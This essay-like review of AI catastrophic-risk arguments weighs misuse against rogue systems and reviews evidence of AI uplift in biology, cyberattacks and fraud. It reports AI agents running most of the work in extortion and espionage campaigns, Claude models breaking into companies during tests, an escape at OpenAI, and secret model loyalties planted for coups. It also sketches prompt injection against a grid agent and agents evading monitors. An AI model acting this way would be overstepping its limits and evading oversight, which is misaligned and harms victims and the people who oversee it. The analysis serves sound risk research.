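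The reply about slow response is the best of these, but it assumes that people keep the means to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains how they might lose them. States and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies more of these, states and companies will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to insist on a correction. That would be a reason to expect the harm to be permanent, which Kasirzadeh's list of harms doesn't provide by itself. It also narrows the claim, because biased hiring tools and deleted databases contribute little to this process, however many there are, while a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes contributes a lot. The accumulative hypothesis therefore supports work on present harms that damage a society's ability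 to correct itself, but gives no particular reason to link other present harms to extinction.

### The argument that safety work makes the final failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that preventing small failures could be harmful, not just a waste of effort. They ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before falling, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones, and it would be wrong to give it to her. They think safety work may similarly let AI systems become more powerful before they fail, and so make the failure worse.

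The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would also work.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
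4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

Together these imply that we should not provide AI safety. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, and they exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't help the instruments become more dangerous. Under their definition, none of the failures of 2025 and 2026 comes close to the fall. The hospital fault that kills 10,000 patients would only just qualify, and they would have to say it might be better to let it happen.

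Cappelen and his co-authors expect some readers, whom they call optimists, to reject the first premise because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Commercial flying is an encouraging precedent. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Safety improved 39-fold, while the number of people a single crash could kill grew far less. Cappelen and his co-authors would answer that the damage AI can do may have no limit, so safety would have to become almost perfect. They compare this to hitting ever smaller targets on a dartboard, whereas doing damage takes no precision. They add that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that even if AI's power to protect us keeps pace on average with its power to harm us, a brief lapse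 could be fatal. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever be zero, but they fall well short of making a failure certain, especially since people might decide not to build the most dangerous systems.

The argument does not require certainty that a later failure will happen, but it does depend on how likely that failure is. Suppose a system would kill 10,000 people if it failed this year and 100,000 if it failed next year. Without a safety measure, it will fail this year. With the measure, it gets through this year and has a probability q of failing next year. If an early failure would persuade people to abandon or repair the technology, expected deaths are 10,000 without the measure and 100,000 × q with it. The measure does more harm than good only if q is above 10 per cent.

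Now suppose that the early failure changes nothing, so that the system has the same chance of failing next year whether or not it failed this year:

without the measure: 10,000 + 100,000 × q deaths

with the measure: 100,000 × q deaths

The measure saves 10,000 lives whatever the value of q, so the second premise is true only if an early failure does a great deal to prevent a later one. This condition is easy to miss in the climber's story because a climber with broken legs stops climbing, whereas an AI industry might carry on after an early failure.

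Cappelen and his co-authors consider an objection about a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes his first attack bigger, but obviously we should save it. They reply that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but elsewhere they argue that people and organisations apply the lessons of one AI failure too slowly to keep up with the technology. If so, ten thousand deaths would bring little protection, and the case for allowing them fails. If people do learn quickly, they may not need ten thousand deaths to do so. OpenAI, for example, stopped training after an escape that hurt nobody.

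Another approach is to limit the damage when a failure occurs, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as preparing an antiviral drug for a known infection. They doubt that such measures can contain an extremely powerful system, since nobody can bring back the dead, and they warn that mitigation may change the timing of failures, with the later ones doing the most harm. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could grab them while falling as well as while climbing.

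The third premise is the strongest part of the argument, but whether it holds depends on the safety measure. A test that leads a company to withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't help that model become more powerful. Neither does publishing an incident or giving a regulator the power to stop a training run. Better containment can help AI become more powerful, much as chalk helps a climber go higher. OpenAI's halt system and offline training are sensible precautions, but they also allowed the company to go back to building more capable models. Cappelen and his co-authors add that AI which seems safe will attract more investment, and so reach dangerous levels of power sooner. A government that pays for containment should therefore want something else in return, such as an agreed point at which training stops if the containment fails again.

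## Rogue systems or people using capable systems: which is the greater danger

A reliable off switch keeps an AI system under its owner's control, but it does not protect against an owner who wants to do harm. Some researchers therefore think people with capable systems are a greater danger than systems that escape. Others reply that even the most destructive person has limits that a rogue superintelligence would not have.

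### The case for worrying about people first

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considered people misusing AI a greater danger than AI acting on its own. In *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, he said advanced AI could well be a significant threat if nobody regulated it or ran institutes for its safety, but that almost all of the probability lay in "misuse by bad actors". He put the chance of autonomous AI becoming one of our major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. He worried more about someone taking control of every car connected to the internet and using them as weapons.

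Davis said he would be surprised if AI matched people in every area within fifty years, because computers lacked common sense, could not represent the meaning of what they read or saw, and were not built on a good theory of learning. He didn't think deep learning, the method behind today's models, was aimed at these problems. This part of his case has held up badly. He said a program that could answer questions about a simple story or a film would impress him, and deep-learning models now routinely do both. Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his forecast for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

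Faster progress, however, weakens Davis's estimate less than one might expect. He put the chance of something going wrong over his whole forecast period at less than 1%, and 150 years of that period would have remained even if AI had taken fifty years to match people. His low figure must therefore rest largely on two other beliefs: that great intelligence doesn't bring great power, and that it isn't hard to build a machine you can turn off.

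On the first belief, Davis argued that people in a Neolithic village could kill a genius from 2019, whatever the genius knew. That is true of a genius with one body, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and deleting one doesn't harm the others. Davis made two exceptions to his argument about the off switch. Turning off a system that runs the power grid may do too much harm, and a malicious designer may build a machine that nobody can stop. The first exception becomes more important as more utilities, hospitals and banks rely on AI.

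Davis also named evidence that would change his mind, such as a finding that some AI systems inherently become malevolent or develop purposes of their own. Anthropic found that the Claude models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 were recklessly pursuing their assigned task, so they don't meet that condition. But they did the damage without any bad actor directing them.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* gives a reason to put misuse first that doesn't depend on slow AI progress. On this view, misalignment becomes a serious problem when people can no longer thoroughly check what a system produces. A much weaker system can already do meaningful harm if someone uses it for that purpose, so deliberate harm should come well before harm from misalignment. That order seems plausible for the largest harms. It seems less so for smaller ones, because people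 don't always check the work they could check, and an agent can take hundreds of simple steps before anyone reads the first.

### Power, whoever holds it

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that both sides give too much importance to whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) escapes control. He thinks the basic danger is the power it would give to whoever or whatever directs it. He objects when people summarise this as a worry about misuse, because he takes rogue systems seriously too.

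Nielsen starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature is always dual use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. A system that makes great discoveries may likewise come across what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing almost everyone. Nobody knows of one today, and there may not be one. If there is, superintelligence could reveal it centuries before people would otherwise have found it, and greatly reduce the skill needed to use it. The danger would be the same whether a cult or a rogue machine followed the recipe.

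Nielsen argues that enormous destruction can be cheap, though many people feel it can't be. His example is fire, which one person can start for nothing. By an estimate he cites, fire protection cost the United States $273 billion in 2014, and fires still caused $55 billion in losses. He adds that designing a better match wouldn't make fire safe, because safety also depends on the fire's surroundings, including buildings. He thinks the same is true of AI, so a well-behaved system may still be unsafe in a world that hasn't prepared for it.

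More controversially, Nielsen argues that alignment research can increase the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race for superintelligence. Nielsen believes that alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have, in many cases, raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

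This argument resembles the one about giving chalk to a climber, but it assumes that companies will sell whatever safety research makes saleable, not that a fall is certain. The assumption fits research that makes a chatbot more pleasant fairly well, though nobody knows how much later the race would have started without that research. It fits other alignment work less well, such as tests that lead a company to withhold a model.

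Nielsen's practical advice is more moderate than his accusation. He accepts that a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but can make the swimming worse if the swimmer trains nothing else. Companies will pay for the alignment their customers want, so he advises researchers to do the work the market neglects, such as improving institutions and defences outside the companies. A researcher can accept this advice without believing that colleagues at Anthropic are bringing extinction closer.

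His claim that control isn't fundamental is harder to accept, because the danger depends on how many people hold the power as well as on how great it is. Suppose each person with access to a system has a one in a million chance each year of using it for mass killing. If a million people have access, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent a year. If a thousand have access, it is about 0.1 per cent. This is why Bengio could write that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. But such a restriction works only if the system stays where its owners put it, so controlling systems is part of limiting who has the power.

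### What obedience prevents

Whether a system obeys and whether its user means well are separate questions, which gives four cases.

| | The user means well | The user means harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system obeys** | The work gets done, apart from honest mistakes | The system carries out the harm |
| **The system disobeys** | The system does something its user didn't want, which could be trivial or catastrophic | A refusal protects the victims, but a system with harmful aims of its own could do something worse |

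Perfect obedience would eliminate the bottom row but leave the top right-hand case unchanged. In *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk*, Matuschak gives the example of an AI that is perfectly aligned with a terrorist's values and makes a biological weapon. To prevent this by alignment alone, people would have to keep every such system permanently under the control of someone with good values.

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, sorts harms by which parties are at odds. When someone uses AI to commit fraud, the user is at odds with society, but the system does what the user wants. A system that people have lost control of is at odds with both its user and society. The word "alignment" makes this difference easy to miss because it doesn't specify whom the system is aligned with.

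Developers therefore train their models to obey people who mean well and refuse people who don't. Rather than simply obey, such a model has to judge intentions, usually from a few lines of text, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a million people ask a model sensitive questions about biology, and 100 of them mean harm. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the honest ones will stop 99 dangerous people, let one through, and block about 10,000 honest people. Blocking so many honest users will put the company under pressure to loosen the filter.

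Microsoft has had to choose between these aims for its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

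That ranking deals mainly with the bottom row of the table. But Gibson (2026) notes in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the draft also sets limits on behaviour. A model that keeps to those limits will have to disobey a user who asks it to cross them. The two requirements are compatible as long as the model disobeys only by declining to act. It can refuse to design a virus and still let someone switch it off. A malicious user could then stop a useful system but couldn't make it do harm.

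This arrangement fails if switching the system off would itself cause harm, for instance because the system was protecting a hospital's network. It also fails if the malicious person can retrain the model. Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, also points out that Microsoft's code doesn't bind the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A rule that puts human control first must also specify which humans have that control.

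### When the person in control is the danger

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. They failed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse to take part.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three ways a coup could happen. A head of state could openly deploy military systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that would remain when the army or the civil service adopted them. Or the head of a company could keep its most capable system from everyone else and use thousands of copies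 to plan and carry out a takeover.

The misusers here are the governments and developers that most safety measures rely on to stop misuse. In the table's terms, the KGB officers were a disobedient part of the system, and their disobedience protected the public. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup whoever gives the order, to let auditors look for secret loyalties in the models, and to share powerful capabilities with other institutions that can check their use.

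Progress in controlling AI doesn't solve the problem of misuse. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* points out that any method that can reliably direct a system towards the flourishing of all life could also direct it towards anything else, so some person or group would have to choose. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio separates the technical problem of controlling AI from the political problem of coordinating the people and states that build it. He observes that with perfect coordination we wouldn't need a technical solution, because everyone could agree not to build systems that might escape. Perfect technical control wouldn't guarantee a solution to the political problem. This is a strong reason not to treat alignment as the whole of AI safety, though perfect coordination is hardly more likely than perfect control.

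A coup still needs physical force, and armies and police forces consist mostly of people. The danger therefore depends on how far governments automate them. A legislature could require human crews or bar any one company from supplying every unit, but it would have to resist the argument that automation saves soldiers' lives and the fear that a rival will automate first. Automating these forces might also make the harm harder to reverse. Dictatorships often end when officers change sides or citizens stop cooperating, and a ruler with machines that follow orders would depend less on both groups.

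Measures against terrorists can make this problem worse. Bengio warns that if only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories could become dangerously powerful. He proposes a network of independent, non-profit laboratories in several democracies, which would share their progress and could not seek military or economic dominance. If one country turned authoritarian, the others would have comparable systems, but having more laboratories would also give thieves more targets.

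### The case for putting rogue systems first

All these arguments assume that somebody will be able to direct the most capable systems, which MIRI denies. Whoever builds a technology can normally use it to gain an advantage, but MIRI writes that with anything like present methods, you would not have an artificial superintelligence (ASI) because "the ASI has you". A terrorist, a dictator and an elected government would all lose control of it in the same way. On this view, worrying about the wrong people getting superintelligence first is pointless, because they would be unable to direct it to their own ends.

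MIRI also thinks that a rogue superintelligence would be a far more dangerous opponent than any person. A human attacker has to sleep, usually needs accomplices and may be afraid of prison. MIRI asks us to imagine, at the least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer.

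Bengio writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that hatred and delusion have always driven some people to violence, but one person generally hasn't had the means to cause a catastrophe for all humanity. Societies have built their police forces and computer security to deal with attackers whose means are limited in this way. In his later FAQ, Bengio gives the example of security software designed to stop one carefully written piece of malicious code, which might not cope with a great variety of attacks launched at once.

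This comparison is unfair in one respect. The alternative to a rogue superintelligence is a person who controls an obedient one, and that person would also have its speed and many copies. The person would still usually want a habitable planet and might fear punishment. These motives reduce the danger somewhat, but they wouldn't restrain a suicidal cult.

A better argument for the view that rogue systems are the greater danger is that a general failure of alignment could disable society's defences, while misuse would leave most of them intact. If AI systems generally do as they are told, the police and the army will have obedient systems too, and probably more of them than the attacker. But if the method for making systems obey doesn't work, the defenders' systems may have the same fault as the rogue system they are fighting.

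MIRI's argument applies only to systems that are too capable for anyone to control. A far weaker model can help a poisoner, who can misuse it because it does what he asks. Misuse could therefore be the greater danger for some years, and rogue systems later. How much each matters depends partly on how long the first period lasts, which nobody knows.

Bengio put both dangers into one formula. *A* is the probability that within ten years a medium-sized company will be able to afford to build a superhuman AI. Given that, *B* is the probability that someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic, and *C* is the probability that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the probability that existing defences will protect us if either happens. The risk of catastrophe is then:

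A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

If *A*, *B* and *C* are each 50 per cent and *D* is 80 per cent, the risk is 7.5 per cent. Eliminating misalignment, so that *C* is zero, reduces the risk only to 5 per cent, as does eliminating misuse. Each removes a third of the risk because either danger is enough on its own.

The formula uses the same *D* for both dangers, but the two camps disagree mainly about how likely defences are to fail against each. Suppose instead that defences fail against 10 per cent of deliberate attacks and 50 per cent of rogue systems. If the other figures, which are also assumed rather than measured, stay the same, misuse alone would carry a risk of 2.5 per cent and rogue systems alone a risk of 12.5 per cent. Someone who believes, like Davis, that people could simply turn off a disobedient machine would reverse the two failure rates and conclude that misuse is the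 greater danger.

### Cases with two causes

Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one on purpose. In 2023 a prankster set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It was far too weak to do so. A much more capable version would begin as misuse, because a person chose its goal, but its creator might be unable to stop it if he changed his mind. In that case, arresting him would not stop it either.

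Criminals can also take over someone else's AI system. Suppose the agent running a regional electricity grid reads maintenance reports, and a gang sends it one containing a hidden instruction to overload a power line. Language models receive both their owner's instructions and the documents they read as text, and can mistake one for the other. The attack would be misuse by the gang, but also a malfunction from the utility's point of view, because its agent followed a stranger's orders. Better training of the model could prevent this, as could requiring a person to confirm any dangerous command.

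In other cases nobody intends the harm, but somebody knowingly takes the risk. Bengio imagines an army that tells an agent to destroy the enemy's computer systems and gives it a lot of freedom to increase its chances of success. The agent treats the enemy's people as obstacles and attacks them too. The killing is a case of misalignment, since the commanders didn't order it. But they had reason to expect something like it, and a court might hold them responsible, as it would a drunk driver who caused a crash. Describing this only as a rogue system would understate the commanders' responsibility.

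People and AI systems can also divide the planning. An intelligence agency might choose the target and timing of an attack while an AI system finds the weaknesses and writes the code. The system needs no aims of its own, and the officers need very little technical skill. This arrangement gives defenders some advantages, because the officers leave a trail when they communicate with the system and can supervise only so many operations at once. Both advantages shrink as the system takes over more of the planning. If the officers contributed only a sentence stating the goal, it would be hard to say whether they were using the system or had merely started it.

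### Defences against one danger or both

Davis thought that engineers should deal with badly designed systems and politicians with bad people. Some defences divide this way, but several of the most useful don't.

| Defence | Against people who misuse AI | Against rogue systems |
|---|---|---|
| Making models do exactly what their users intend | No, and it may help the misuser | Yes |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Yes, until someone removes the training | Very little |
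| Checking customers' identities and prosecuting offenders | Yes, except against people who control the police | Only by discouraging reckless owners |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Yes | Yes, because a system finds it harder to copy itself elsewhere |
| Monitoring agents, with the power to stop them | Yes, if they run on the developer's computers | Yes, if they can't evade the monitor |
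| Auditing models for hidden aims | Yes, against insiders who plant them | Yes |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software flaws | Yes | Yes, though a superintelligence might find other routes |
| Dividing control of powerful systems among several institutions | Yes, especially against leaders | Somewhat, if the other institutions' systems remain under control |
| Halting work on more capable systems | Yes, for abilities that don't exist yet | Yes |

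The defences that work against both rogue systems and people misusing capable ones don't depend on knowing who is behind an attack. A company that screens DNA orders can turn down a dangerous sequence whether the customer is a cultist or an AI agent using a false name. An auditor can look for hidden aims in a model without knowing whether they arose by accident in training or an insider put them there. A government that can't decide which danger is greater could sensibly pay for these defences first, along with better security for model weights.

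The hardest choice is whether developers should publish their models' weights. Publication lets outsiders look for hidden loyalties and prevents a few companies from monopolising the technology. It also lets anyone remove a model's refusals and run copies that the developer can't monitor or shut down. Nielsen somewhat reluctantly favours open frontier models because outsiders can test them harder and more transparently. That is hard to reconcile with his fear of recipes for ruin, since a tester who found one in an open model could not recall the copies.

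## How far AI has helped people do serious harm

Publishing a model's weights adds to the danger only if the model provides uplift, meaning help that attackers could not have got elsewhere. Evidence about uplift comes from trials and from reports of real misuse. In trials, researchers compare people working with AI to people working without it, but the task has to be a harmless substitute for the real crime. AI companies and the police can report what criminals and spies have done with AI, but nobody knows what they would have done without it.

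### How researchers measure uplift

In a trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they fear, usually novices, and divide them at random into two groups. Both groups get the same task and time limit, but only one gets AI. If 10 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 20 of 100 succeed with both the internet and AI, the uplift is twofold.

The result depends on what the control group uses. Comparing AI with the internet alone measures everything that AI contributes, whereas comparing a new model with one that anyone can already download measures only what the new release adds. The second comparison is reasonable for a company about to publish its own model, but it can mislead a government because small gains compound. Ten successive releases could each raise the success rate by 10 per cent over the one before, too little for most trials to detect, and together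 they would raise it 2.6-fold.

A trial also leaves out most of the steps in an attack. Someone planning a biological attack would have to find materials and a place to work, do the work, avoid the police and cause an outbreak. Suppose there are five such stages, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance of getting through all five is 1 in 100,000. If AI doubles the chance at one stage, the overall chance rises to 2 in 100,000, but if it doubles the chance at every stage, the overall chance rises to 32 in 100,000. A trial of a single stage wouldn't show which of these had happened. Volunteers also have less time and motivation than a determined attacker, and the organisers don't let them get help from people trained in biology.

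### Biology

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing the work, and researchers tested the size of that difference in the summer of 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed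 the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

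The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because almost everyone failed. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have missed it about two times in three. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. The trial also did not test whether AI helps people obtain a laboratory and materials, which the organisers supplied, or combine the separate tasks into a complete project, which nobody had to do.

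AI helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

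*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is the most natural reading of the two trials, which used models from the same period. But the trials differed in their participants and in how hard the tasks were, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure how much laboratory skill matters.

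Newer models are much stronger, but there is less public evidence about them. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people planned a virology project. Plans made with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. However, plans made with the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so a difference of one or two failures may be due to chance.

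Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the most recent trial, which compared two open-weight models. Twenty novices with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's own model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, which was already available. An expert graded the plans, but nobody tested them. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85 per cent of the Kimi K3 group's total.

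Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because no group worked without AI. The sample is also too small to rule out rare successes. Even if nobody in a group of ten does well, the true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Reflection treats the score of 56 as an outlier that makes the average unreliable. That is statistically correct, but a security service would want to know how that person did it, because one capable attacker is enough to do serious harm.

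Trained biologists may gain more than novices, since they can spot a model's mistakes and already have laboratory skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents can operate specialised design tools for people who couldn't use them alone, and let experts test many more designs. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model could help a trained biologist even if it were mediocre at everything except biology. Hong and colleagues tested only novices, so their result doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists.

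Anthropic has acted before the evidence is conclusive. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the company sells the public a version of its strongest model with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and restricts the version without them. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known biological or chemical weapons. This classification is a precaution, not a finding that anyone has received such help. The review calls for larger human trials and independent assessments.

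Anthropic has not reported a biological attack. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five research projects with possible military uses, in which scientists had evaded the company's controls to use its models. The company doesn't allege that the scientists meant harm. One of them spent weeks planning work on bird flu, but filters confined the project to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help.

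In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it difficult to assess how far practical barriers still hold back people who want biological weapons. The trials suggest that these barriers were high for novices using the models of mid-2025. There is no good public measurement for trained people using the models of late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. But forecasters had also expected AI to more than double the success rate in the first trial.

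### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so AI can do the work itself. Anthropic (August 2025) described a criminal who used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services, and demanded money, in some cases $500,000 or more, to keep stolen data private. The criminal automated essentially every part of the attacks and let the model decide which data to take, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). The model also analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

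Three months later Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people approved a handful of important decisions in each campaign. Claude's false reports of working logins hindered the attackers.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported criminals, activists and spies using similar methods. The table lists some of its 2026 cases alongside the two from 2025.

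| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known successes | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | At least 17 | No separate count | Essentially every part of the attacks |
| Espionage linked to China, reported November 2025 | About 30 | A small number | 80 to 90 per cent of the work |
| Espionage linked to Russia, 2026 | More than 20 | Took email records from at least eight | Worked at every stage, and rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
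| Espionage by a team in Changsha, China, 2026 | About 50 | At least three | Searched for new software flaws around the clock |
| One French-speaking activist, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 | Scouted targets and helped write tools to exploit them |
| Theft from AI companies by a Russian speaker, 2026 | About 30 in four days | At least one; never reached the unreleased model it wanted | Tested websites for weaknesses without supervision |

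Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group did the most damage per break-in. In one case, they broke into a software company's systems and used its access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The activist got into a third of the chosen targets, while the Chinese state-linked group got into only a few of its thirty. A political party's website is usually easier to break into than the networks a state is interested in, so the difference shouldn't be taken as evidence of progress in AI. Anthropic also picked the most notable cases to publish, and its data leave out attackers who used another company's model or went undetected. The company has an interest in making its monitoring look effective. Its figures are still the best available, since few victims would publish as much.

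In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that used AI to change its own behaviour during an attack. By May 2026 the group was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". The same month, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which Google believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the flaw.

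OpenAI puts more emphasis on what has stayed the same. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found attackers fitting AI into their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". The February 2026 report of the same title added that attackers typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several companies' models in one operation. This means each company sees only part of some attacks.

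### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the other steps in the hack needed no AI. The tool belonged to Binance, and Segal said the new thing was not that the attacker had AI but that "the victim did". If he is right, AI gave the thieves another way in but did not make them more skilful.

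How much of the $6.3 billion should count as harm from AI depends on what the thieves would have done without the tool. If they had a 90% chance of stealing the money some other way, the tool's expected contribution is $630 million, and if they had a 10% chance, it is about $5.7 billion. An investigation can establish which steps the thieves took, but not how likely they were to succeed without the tool. There is some reason to think that chance was high. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and that theft is not known to have involved a hijacked AI tool.

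The case also differs from the usual reports of misuse because the AI company's customer was the victim. Anthropic or OpenAI can ban a customer who asks for help with a theft, but here, limiting what the tool was allowed to do inside Binance would have been more useful than checking who had an account with the company that made the model.

### Fraud and sexual images

AI also helps people do harm that is much smaller than a $6.3 billion theft but affects far more victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found such harms well documented but had little systematic data on how common or severe they were. The FBI has since published a first count for the United States. In 2025 it received roughly 22,000 complaints of internet crime that mentioned AI, with losses of almost $900 million, or an average of about $40,000 each. That was about 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion in losses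 reported to it that year. The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell that AI generated a message or voice, or lower, because some people blame AI for ordinary fraud.

In an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues in 2024, 54 per cent of the people who received personalised phishing emails written entirely by AI clicked on the link. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while ordinary mass emails got only 12 per cent of recipients to click. The study had just 101 participants, but it suggests that AI lets criminals send persuasive, personalised emails to far more people than they could write to themselves.

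Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps that worked this way. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people exchanged messages with more than 4,700 fake profiles, and had to pay to keep talking. Claude wrote about 2.4 million of the messages. The operators also included about one real person for every three fake profiles, who could appear on a video call if a customer became suspicious. Anthropic doesn't say how much money the customers lost.

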